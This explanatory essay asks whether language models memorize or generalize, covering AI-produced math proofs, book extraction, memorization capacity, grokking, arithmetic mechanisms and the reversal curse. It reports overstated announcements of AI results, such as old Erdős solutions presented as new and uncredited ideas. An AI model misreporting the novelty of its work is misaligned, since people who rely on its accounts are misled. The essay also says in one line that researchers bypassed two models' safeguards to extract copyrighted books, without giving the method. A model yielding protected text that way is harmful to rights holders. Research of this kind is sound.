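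Mathematicians had proved only special cases in more than 60 years, and Bloom calls the new proof "surprisingly short and elegant". He cautions that experts have yet to digest the five solutions. They may still find that parts of the argument resemble earlier work, but the model can't have memorized a complete proof that nobody had written.

Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29. Many of the solutions came from a large release by OpenAI. The latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch had tested was June 2026, before any of the solutions appeared.

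### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. These include solutions to Erdős problems, and Epoch's page links to the Lean proofs of those solutions.

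People have to check the other main results, which takes much longer. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

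IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most striking claims, which mathematicians had not confirmed when the papers were released. One is that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, under which all the zeros relevant to the primes have a real part of exactly 1/2.

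In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organization behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof a day later. If the full hypothesis is true, OpenAI's weaker claim is also true, but OpenAI's argument for it could still be invalid. Alpöge steered Claude toward a promising approach, so the result is better evidence of what the two could do together than of what Claude can do alone.

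### How often the models fail

The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, complains that "successes are announced and failures are not". For example, OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, but Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent similar amounts of money on without solving them.

IBTimes Australia gives a rough denominator of 4,000 problems for the October release. The 722 manuscripts are 18 percent of that number, and the 372 families are 9 percent. Neither figure is a true success rate, since some manuscripts contain only partial results and OpenAI left out results it judged less significant.

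First Proof is a test made of problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that in the first round, OpenAI considered at least five of its model's ten attempts likely correct. Experts found a mistake in another attempt that OpenAI had been confident about. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a second round with four systems, and a separate project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-writing program on statements of Erdős problems.

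| Test or release | Problems or statements | Solved | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, OpenAI's model | 10 | At least 5 likely correct | Experts |
| First Proof, second round, four systems | 10 | 7 by at least one system | Expert referees |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 | 9 | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős, Astra, fixed budget | 68 | 2 | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős, Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 | Lean |
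| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 722 manuscripts in 372 families | Lean for about 42% of main results |

The success rates vary widely because the problems differ widely. Astra's 3 percent on the fixed-budget Erdős test can't support the claim that models generalize less well than people, because until August 2026 people had settled none of the 68 conjectures. First Proof suits that comparison better because people had solved every problem in it, but those people were specialists who had chosen the questions themselves.

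### Results that were less new than they seemed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as "open", replied that the label meant only that he didn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. This was useful literature research, but not evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems.

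A correct formal proof can settle an easier question than people think. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system had solved Erdős problem 124. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* reports Tao's explanation that Erdős left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem. Without that condition, the answer followed from a known result.

Some of OpenAI's ten August results were new theorems that relied heavily on uncredited ideas. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, a proof about packing balls in many dimensions depended on an argument from a 2016 paper, and a proof in group theory combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, nonetheless called the group theory result "creative". Missing credit is a serious fault, but it doesn't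 mean the complete proofs were already in the literature.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. That doesn't establish that Claude used those findings in Anthropic's project. But the findings may never have been published, and if they weren't, a search of published papers wouldn't reveal whether Claude had used them.

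A similar dispute surrounds OpenAI's September solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of following an approach that he and Alpöge had been exploring with AI tools, including OpenAI's own. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

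### Testing the rival explanations

Unnoticed prior work is the explanation closest to memorization. Specialists can search for earlier texts and check whether any contained the whole solution or only some of its methods. Only a whole solution would be consistent with the strict claim. For unpublished work, investigators would need records showing what people had given the system and whether it could later draw on that material, through training or otherwise.

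**Human help** is easy to rule out if a program runs the model from start to finish and nobody intervenes, as in Epoch's test. Otherwise, researchers can publish the full conversation. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt went further in a paper described in The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, labeling every paragraph as written by a person or an AI and linking to the prompts. For the unit distance proof, Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics in one go and that people later used another AI tool to improve the presentation. OpenAI published only an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, so outsiders can't fully check this account.

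**Large-scale search with a checker** means that a system generates many candidate proofs until one passes. This does not support the strict claim, because a proof found by search is still new. The model must also have learned which steps are promising, because even with only 10 choices per step, there would be 10³⁰ possible 30-step proofs, too many to search blindly. But search can make a system look much more reliable than it is, so testers should fix the search budget in advance, count every attempt and repeat the successful ones.

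When Epoch repeated Astra's results, the success rate varied widely between conjectures. Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, so those successes were not rare luck. On a first look, Bloom thought each set contained three distinct arguments. But Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts, so a single failed run would have given the wrong impression of what it could do.

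None of these checks measures how far a model can go beyond known methods. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a test proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak that would come closer to measuring this. A theorem-proving system would get only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a famous result in number theory, with no outside data or theory. Success would be very strong evidence against the retrieval claim, but failure would be much harder to interpret, because hardly any mathematician could prove the result under those conditions either.

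## Memorized text and general rules in the same network

Language models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and they can also recite long passages from published books. One network can hold both general rules and stored text, so the proofs that defenders cite are compatible with the recitation that critics cite.

### Recovering books from chatbots

Extraction means prompting a model to reproduce training text word for word, or nearly so. In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50.

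A match doesn't always mean that the model memorized the text. As Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?*, a model may be able to work out 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen the answer, and it will write "cat" 1,000 times if asked. A long passage from a novel is much better evidence of memorization. If a model that had never seen the novel could guess each word correctly half the time, its chance of getting 100 words in a row right would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰.

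In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave a model the opening words of a book and told it to continue exactly. If the continuation roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order.

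These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have stored. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which partly explains its low score.

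Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorized. None of the four models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. Every model failed, so the models evidently couldn't work out a novel's wording from its first lines.

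GPT-4.1 produced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* that met the researchers' standard, but its text had the right characters and followed the events of the opening scene in different words. This fits Chiang's comparison of language models to lossy compression, but the four books recovered from Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't, because that model kept nearly all of their exact wording.

### How much a model can store

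Extraction can show that a model stored a particular book, but not how much it has stored in total. To measure the total, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorization.

They measured the improvement in bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Each token in the random strings came from a list of 2,048, or 2¹¹, so it carried 11 bits, and a string of 64 tokens carried 704. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability *p*, recording that token with the model's help takes only −log₂ *p* further bits. If *p* is one-half, that is 1 bit, so the model has supplied the other 10.

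The researchers added up these savings over all the strings and repeated the experiment with more and more strings. The total rose, then leveled off because the model had no room for more. A model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Their example of a modern model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Ahmed and colleagues count 50 tokens as about 38 words, so the training text is about 11.4 trillion words long. At five or six characters per word, including the space, that is roughly 60 terabytes of plain text, nearly 17,000 times what the model could store.

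Morris and colleagues give a much lower figure for the same text, about 7 terabytes. That is less than half a byte per token, which is too little for uncompressed text. But even 7 terabytes is more than 1,900 times the model's estimated capacity.

The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is uncertain because it comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than the model in the example. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data measurement on another family of small models and got only about 0.8 bits. But the conclusion holds whichever estimate is right. The 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk, so even if every bit stored training text, 60 terabytes would be nearly 1,900 times too much.

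Compression lets a model store more text, but not all of it. Spread over 15 trillion tokens, 28.8 billion bits come to one bit for every 520 tokens. Even if the model's general knowledge of language let it predict every token with a probability of one-half, storing the exact text would take one bit per token, or 520 times the available capacity. That general knowledge is itself a form of generalization, so a critic who relies on compression to fit more text into the model has to credit the model with more rules.

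The model's capacity of 3.6 gigabytes is too small to store all its training text, but it leaves plenty of room for famous books. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 80,000 words, or roughly half a megabyte of plain text. The model could hold more than 7,000 such novels if it held nothing else, and many more with compression. Famous books are likely candidates for storage because the web contains many copies of them and quotations from them, so training repeats the same passages. But capacity alone can't show whether the model stored any particular answer.

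Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text, using datasets of different sizes. The models mostly memorized the small datasets. They began to predict new text better only when the data exceeded their capacity. One explanation is that a model without room for every example has to save space by storing what the examples have in common.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes a similar change in diffusion models, which typically produce images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The simplest example uses points on a circle instead of images. A model trained on two points returned to those two points. A model trained on nine also settled on a few points that were not in the training data, and a model trained on 1,000 learned the whole circle.

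The second stage resembles what the retrieval claim describes, since the extra patterns can be blends of stored examples. In the image models, these patterns became more common as memorization declined, then rarer as generalization increased. If language models develop similarly, the retrieval claim might be right about a model trained on too little data but wrong about the same model trained on more.

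### Why storage does not exclude rules

A network with the capacity to memorize its data doesn't necessarily do so. The best-known demonstration of this capacity is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck". With the same settings as before, the networks learned the random labels perfectly. On new images they were wrong 90 percent of the time, the same as guessing among ten categories.

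When trained with the correct labels, the same kinds of network also fit their training images almost perfectly, but they did well on new images too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this was puzzling because, according to the classical account, a system generalizes if it is too simple to fit arbitrary data, and these networks could easily fit arbitrary data.

The experiment undermines two inferences in the argument about language models. The networks trained on random labels had perfect scores on their training data, so a perfect score doesn't mean that a network found a rule. Nor does the ability to store every training example mean that a network only stored them, since the networks trained on correct labels had that ability and still generalized. The experiment doesn't explain why they generalized.

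In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argues that a system sometimes has to memorize to do well on new cases. He observes that real data usually contain a few common types of example and many rare ones. Suppose one in ten of the birds a classifier will encounter belongs to a species with only one photograph in the training set. A system that learned only the patterns shared by several photographs would have to guess at those species, while one that had stored each species' photograph and label could recognize a similar-looking bird.

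Feldman's mathematical results are about classification, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that they may not carry over to more typical datasets. Storing labels can also make a system worse if many of them are wrong. But the basic point applies well to factual questions. No general rule gives the birthday of a minor composer, so a model without a search tool can answer only if it has stored the date or something that implies it.

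Stored examples may also help with new combinations. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument to cases that combine several rare features. For instance, a system that has stored one example of a rare animal and one of a rare setting might have to recognize the animal in that setting.

A model can also learn facts by rote and use them later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) first had eight language models memorize pairs of items joined by a meaningless token. To take an invented example, a model might repeatedly see a person's name, the token and a city. The researchers then trained the models on a small set of meaningful prompts, such as "Where was this person born?" The models learned to answer such prompts from the pairs they had memorized. Their internal representation of the meaningless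 token also became similar to that of the meaningful wording.

A model that had only memorized the drilled sequences couldn't have answered this way, because those sequences contained only the meaningless token. The generalization is fairly limited, however, since the models had probably learned something about relations such as "born in" in earlier training and only had to connect the new token to one of them. The experiment shows that rote learning needn't prevent generalization, but it doesn't show that rote learning leads to general rules for new kinds of problem.

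### A network that replaced its stored answers

Researchers have watched a general rule replace memorized answers in very small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 numbers. They gave it half the possible problems and kept the rest for testing. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3.

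Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training problems right. On the half of the problems it hadn't trained on, its accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only after close to a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late improvement "grokking". An observer who stopped at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

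With the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, however, networks memorized the training answers but never generalized in the time allowed, even when they trained on 95 percent of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained such a network to add numbers on a 113-number clock, using 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They examined its parameters and found that it added numbers by turning them into rotations.

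For example, the ordinary sum of 55 and 71 is 126, and 126 − 113 = 13. On the clock, 55 is a turn of 55/113 of a full circle, or about 175.2 degrees, and 71 is a turn of about 226.2 degrees. Together they make about 401.4 degrees, which is one full circle plus 41.4 degrees. A turn of 41.4 degrees is about 13/113 of a circle, so the answer is 13.

The network represents each turn by its sine and cosine. If *w* is the angle for one step, it combines the turns for *a* and *b* with a standard identity:

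cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A matching identity gives the sine. For each possible answer *c*, the network then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when *c* is the correct answer.

With a single small step, the wrong answer 14 would score about 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer 13, which would score 1. The network separates them by using five step sizes at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic step of 1/113 of a circle. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 in total and 14 scores about −2.

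The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing the five step sizes reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95 percent of possible step sizes improved it slightly.

They could now follow the rule as it developed. At different points in training, they removed the five step sizes from the network's output and tested it on the training sums. A network that relied on stored answers would hardly suffer, while one that relied on the rotations would start to fail. They found three stages:

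| Passes through the training data | Accuracy on new sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Low | The network memorizes the training answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | The rotation method gradually develops |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Rises to nearly 100% | The stored answers disappear |

The network suddenly improved on new sums in the last stage, after the general method had formed. Until then the stored answers had interfered with that method, which makes this a case of what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference. From the outside, this failure would look the same as that of a network with no general rule.

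The network lost its stored answers even though it had room to keep them. It had about 226,000 parameters, based on the dimensions in the paper. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is enough to store the answers to its roughly 3,800 training sums about 30 times over.

Nanda and colleagues point instead to weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Training has to keep rebuilding the parameters the network still needs, and large ones need the most rebuilding. The rotation method handles all the sums with smaller parameters than the stored answers require, so the stored answers fade. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes later work by Varma and colleagues that supports this account. They used the same idea of competition between the two methods to predict that a network could also lose its ability to generalize under certain conditions,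 and then confirmed the prediction.

Nanda and colleagues' networks needed weight decay or a similar restraint to generalize this way, but Power and colleagues' division network learned to generalize without it. With enough training data, Nanda and colleagues' networks improved on training sums and new sums together, without the long delay. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) describes conditions that produced a delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and others that removed it from arithmetic.

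We shouldn't expect general rules to replace all the stored text in a large language model. The rotation method made the stored sums unnecessary because it could produce every one of them, but no rule of grammar or storytelling can produce the exact words of *Frankenstein*. A model that has learned such rules therefore still predicts the book better if it also stores the words.

### Arithmetic in large language models

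A small network trained only on modular addition needs one rule. It is less clear how a large language model adds, since it learned arithmetic from general text.

Llama3-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, represents every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token. There are 501,501 additions in which both numbers and the answer stay within that range. Storing every answer would take about 5 million bits, less than 0.02 percent of the 28.8 billion bits of capacity estimated above. The model could easily hold the whole table, so researchers can't use the capacity argument to tell whether it does and have to look inside the model to find out.

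Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for Llama3-8B and three other models. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and required an immediate answer. To find which parts of the network mattered, they replaced one part's output with its output for a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. They then narrowed the search to individual neurons, the units in each layer that each produce one number. About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the performance on each operation.

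Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91 percent responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even.

Several neurons can together identify 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, though none can do so alone. One neuron might increase the probability of answers from 150 to 180, another of answers below 160, and a third of answers ending in 8. Only 158 meets all three conditions. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that no overall procedure coordinates.

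They tested the idea by switching neurons off. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent. Other rules still supported the right answer, which is partly why accuracy didn't fall to zero. Disabling neurons whose rules fit a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules didn't.

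The researchers also looked at the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong. On average, slightly more neurons applied to those problems than to the ones it got right, so the model didn't lack rules for them. But together those neurons gave the correct answer a little less support. This helps explain why a model can solve one subtraction and fail another that seems no harder to a person.

They then followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. The collection of narrow rules grew gradually, and it explained most of the model's arithmetic from the earliest version they examined. Unlike in the modular network, they saw no sign of an earlier method being replaced. But they started with the first version that was already good at arithmetic, so the model may have memorized answers before that.

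Other studies have found more orderly methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Quirke and Barez on transformers that learned to add long numbers by handling the digits in parallel, using different methods for different positions. Nikankin and colleagues cite a finding by Zhou and colleagues that language models with extra training on arithmetic use repeating wave patterns, somewhat like the rotations in the modular network. They accept the finding but regard such patterns as only part of a larger collection of rules.

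A general algorithm and a bag of narrow rules differ only in degree. The rotation method also adds up several partial signals, none of which reliably picks out the answer alone. Together, its five signals favor the correct answer for every pair of numbers, while the rules in Llama3-8B overlap unevenly and sometimes favor the wrong one.

Neither method is strictly memorization. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 applies to thousands of subtractions, including many that no training document contained, but it does not help when the answer is 40,000. A model that relies on such rules generalizes within the familiar range and can fail abruptly outside it, as the weak-generalization claim would predict.

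The study covers only immediate answers from models with no training beyond pretraining. A model that writes out a long addition column by column needs to compute only small sums internally. Its narrow rules can handle those, while the general procedure is in the text it writes. The models studied also treat several digits as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently. They also acknowledge that their categories include only patterns a person would recognize.

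### Which answers depend on particular documents

By Feldman's definition, a system has memorized an example if it gives the right answer after training on that example but probably wouldn't have without it. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a particular example by training a second system with that example left out.

The modular network passes this test for generalization on 70 percent of its sums, because Nanda and colleagues left those sums out of the training data. The novel from July 2025 provides a similar test for books. The models had not trained on it and could not continue it. This test is weaker than training the same model with and without one book, but developers of large models can't afford to repeat training for every document.

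Morris and colleagues made a related comparison with their own small models. They gave the models the beginnings of passages, some from the training text and some that the models had never seen, and checked how often the models completed each kind exactly. When the training data were large enough and contained no duplicates, the two rates were almost the same. The models had completed the training passages by predicting them well, so even an exact match wasn't evidence of storage. This doesn't explain the recovered novels, which were far longer than these 64-token passages.

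Facts depend much more on particular documents. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, even after training on them 100 times. Better rules can't reduce that number much, because most of these facts don't follow from one another. The number of obscure facts a model can recall is so closely tied to its size that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses it to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it.

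Many answers depend on both memorized text and general rules. Charles Darwin was born in 1809 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. A model that says he turned 50 that year has to get the two dates from documents about Darwin, but it can learn subtraction from many documents about other things. The model would probably fail if a developer removed every mention of his birth from the training data, but it might still succeed if the developer removed only the texts that worked out his age in 1859. A critic who said the model had memorized the dates and a defender who said it had worked out the age could both be right.

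### Methods unlike a person's

The modular network adds two numbers by multiplying sines and cosines, which no person does. Some people would take this as a sign that the network can't really add. Millière and Rathkopf call this kind of reasoning *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that any substantial difference between a model's method and a person's shows that the model's method lacks generality, however well the model performs.

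Competence depends on how widely and flexibly a method works. Their own example is addition. A model with a general algorithm would be competent even if people used a different one, but a model that looked up every sum in a giant table would not, because it couldn't handle a sum missing from the table.

They argue that human thought is a reasonable place to start looking, since it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text that people wrote. But they don't accept it as the required standard, because a model could have an ability without using the human method. Experiments should determine whether it does, and a definition that mentions the human method would decide that in advance.

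By this standard, the rotation method is a real but narrow competence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and describes the change in the network as a move "from rote memorization to principled understanding". The network did learn a principle that covers all 12,769 sums. But it has no symbol for any number above 112 and can't switch to a clock of a different size, while a person who understood the principle could work with larger numbers and other clocks.

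Llama3-8B's narrow rules resemble a shortcut that people use. A person might estimate that 226 − 68 is about 160, notice that the answer must end in 8, and settle on 158. The model's rules also fall short, because they sometimes fail to single out the right answer and the model has no reliable procedure to fall back on when it must answer at once.

A critic still has a good reason to care about the method. When a child adds four-digit numbers correctly by carrying, we expect the child to manage six digits too, because we know how carrying extends to longer numbers. When the method is unfamiliar, the same score on four-digit numbers gives us much less reason to expect correct answers on six.

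This is a reason to test an unfamiliar method more widely, not to assume that it will fail. If the model also adds six-digit and twenty-digit numbers correctly, its different method is no longer evidence that it can't add. If its accuracy collapses at five digits, the critic has found a real limit, as they would have in a person who failed there.

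## Failures that do indicate weak generalization

Critics have found real limits of this kind, and their best evidence comes from planned experiments. A failure is strong evidence of weak generalization if it meets four conditions:

1. The system fails systematically, across many problems of one type.
2. A theory that ties the system's abilities to its training data predicted the failure in advance.
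3. The failure remains after testers remove other plausible causes, such as the answer format or too little room to think.
4. Accuracy falls as the problems become less like the training data, while their difficulty stays the same.

Predicting a failure in advance matters because an explanation invented afterward can fit almost any mistake. Difficulty is the hardest factor to hold constant, because unfamiliar problems are often harder in other ways too.

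Even a failure that meets all four conditions doesn't support the strict memorization claim, because a system that had only stored answers would fail on every new problem, including those similar to its training examples.

### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a network trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. Neither the likelihood of the answer nor the frequency of the task should matter to a system that simply follows the instructions.

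"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, but no easier to undo. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

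Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the calculation that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues tested how the likelihood of the correct answer affects GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ciphers when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it wasn't. The instructions and the rule were the same in both conditions, so they can't explain these gaps. Tokenization might explain why GPT-4 was poor at ciphers in general, but it less obviously explains why unlikely answers were so much harder.

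This bias toward ordinary English can be sensible. If a model makes mistakes when it shifts letters, favoring likely words will improve its average score, just as it helps someone read a smudged letter. But a person with a pencil and a printed alphabet could decode an unlikely sentence nearly as well as a likely one, which GPT-4 couldn't do.

In a follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did far better than earlier models on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent when it used first letters, as is usual.

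o1-preview still showed some of the old pattern. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. When every word in a list began with "i", which makes sorting harder, it did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On two tasks, it used far more tokens for the rare version than for the common one, though its accuracy was about the same on both. Accuracy alone can therefore hide the effect of familiarity when both versions of a task are easy.

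The two studies indicate that these models could carry out simple procedures on new material, but less reliably when the task was rare or the answer unlikely, and that training for reasoning reduced this weakness without removing it. The percentages are for models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how large the effect is now.

### Facts learned in one direction

A person who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) found that language models often can't do this with facts they learn in training.

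In "The Reversal Curse", researchers trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about invented people, such as the composer of a nonexistent work called *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, which all began with the person's name for some facts and with the description for others.

GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7 percent of the time when the training sentences began with the description, but never when they began with the name. The way of asking doesn't explain this failure, because after name-first training GPT-3 also assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one when given the description. Larger models, more wordings and extra examples of facts in both orders did not help.

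Next-word prediction helps explain this failure. A sentence that begins with the composer's name trains the model to predict the title from the name, and no training step teaches it the reverse. The retrieval claim also predicts the failure, since the training data contained no near match in the other direction.

The retrieval claim is harder to reconcile with the results when the facts are in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues put the whole set of invented celebrity facts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt and asked the reversed questions. The model answered nearly all of them correctly. After ordinary training on the same facts, without them in the prompt, its accuracy was near zero.

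The celebrities were fictitious, so the model could not have stored the reversed facts beforehand. It could evidently reverse relations in general but did not use this ability while learning. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from controlled experiments, which trace the problem to word order in training rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations.

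Facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge are easier to reverse. Lampinen and colleagues built a system of 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense ones. Training alone was enough for better-than-chance results on reversals, possibly because other facts pointed to the same answer. For example, a text that says birds include eagles may also say that eagles have wings, which gives the model another way to infer that eagles are birds.

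Developers can also change the training data. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out inferences from the facts, including reversals, and then trained on those as well, accuracy rose to about the level reached with the facts in the prompt. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the data in a different way and raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50 percent. Training a model to predict the next token therefore does not make the failure inevitable.

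Models also fail to reverse facts about real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79 percent of the time. They then took the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs and asked it to name each parent's child. GPT-4 succeeded on only 33 percent, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama models without such training had the same weakness.

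*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a smaller gap for GPT-5, which answered 82.9 percent of direct questions and 74 percent of reversed ones. The two studies used different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. When 13 models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The study concludes that models have learned the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it.

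The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that sees Tom Cruise's name in the list can recall who his mother is and check that she matches the question. This requires only recall from son to mother, which the model could already do.

The remaining weakness is in how models learn facts. After training on a fact in one order, a model may be unable to produce it in the other. It can easily make the same inference when the fact is in its prompt, so the claim that models can't reverse a relation at all is too strong.

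### Chess positions that people never reach

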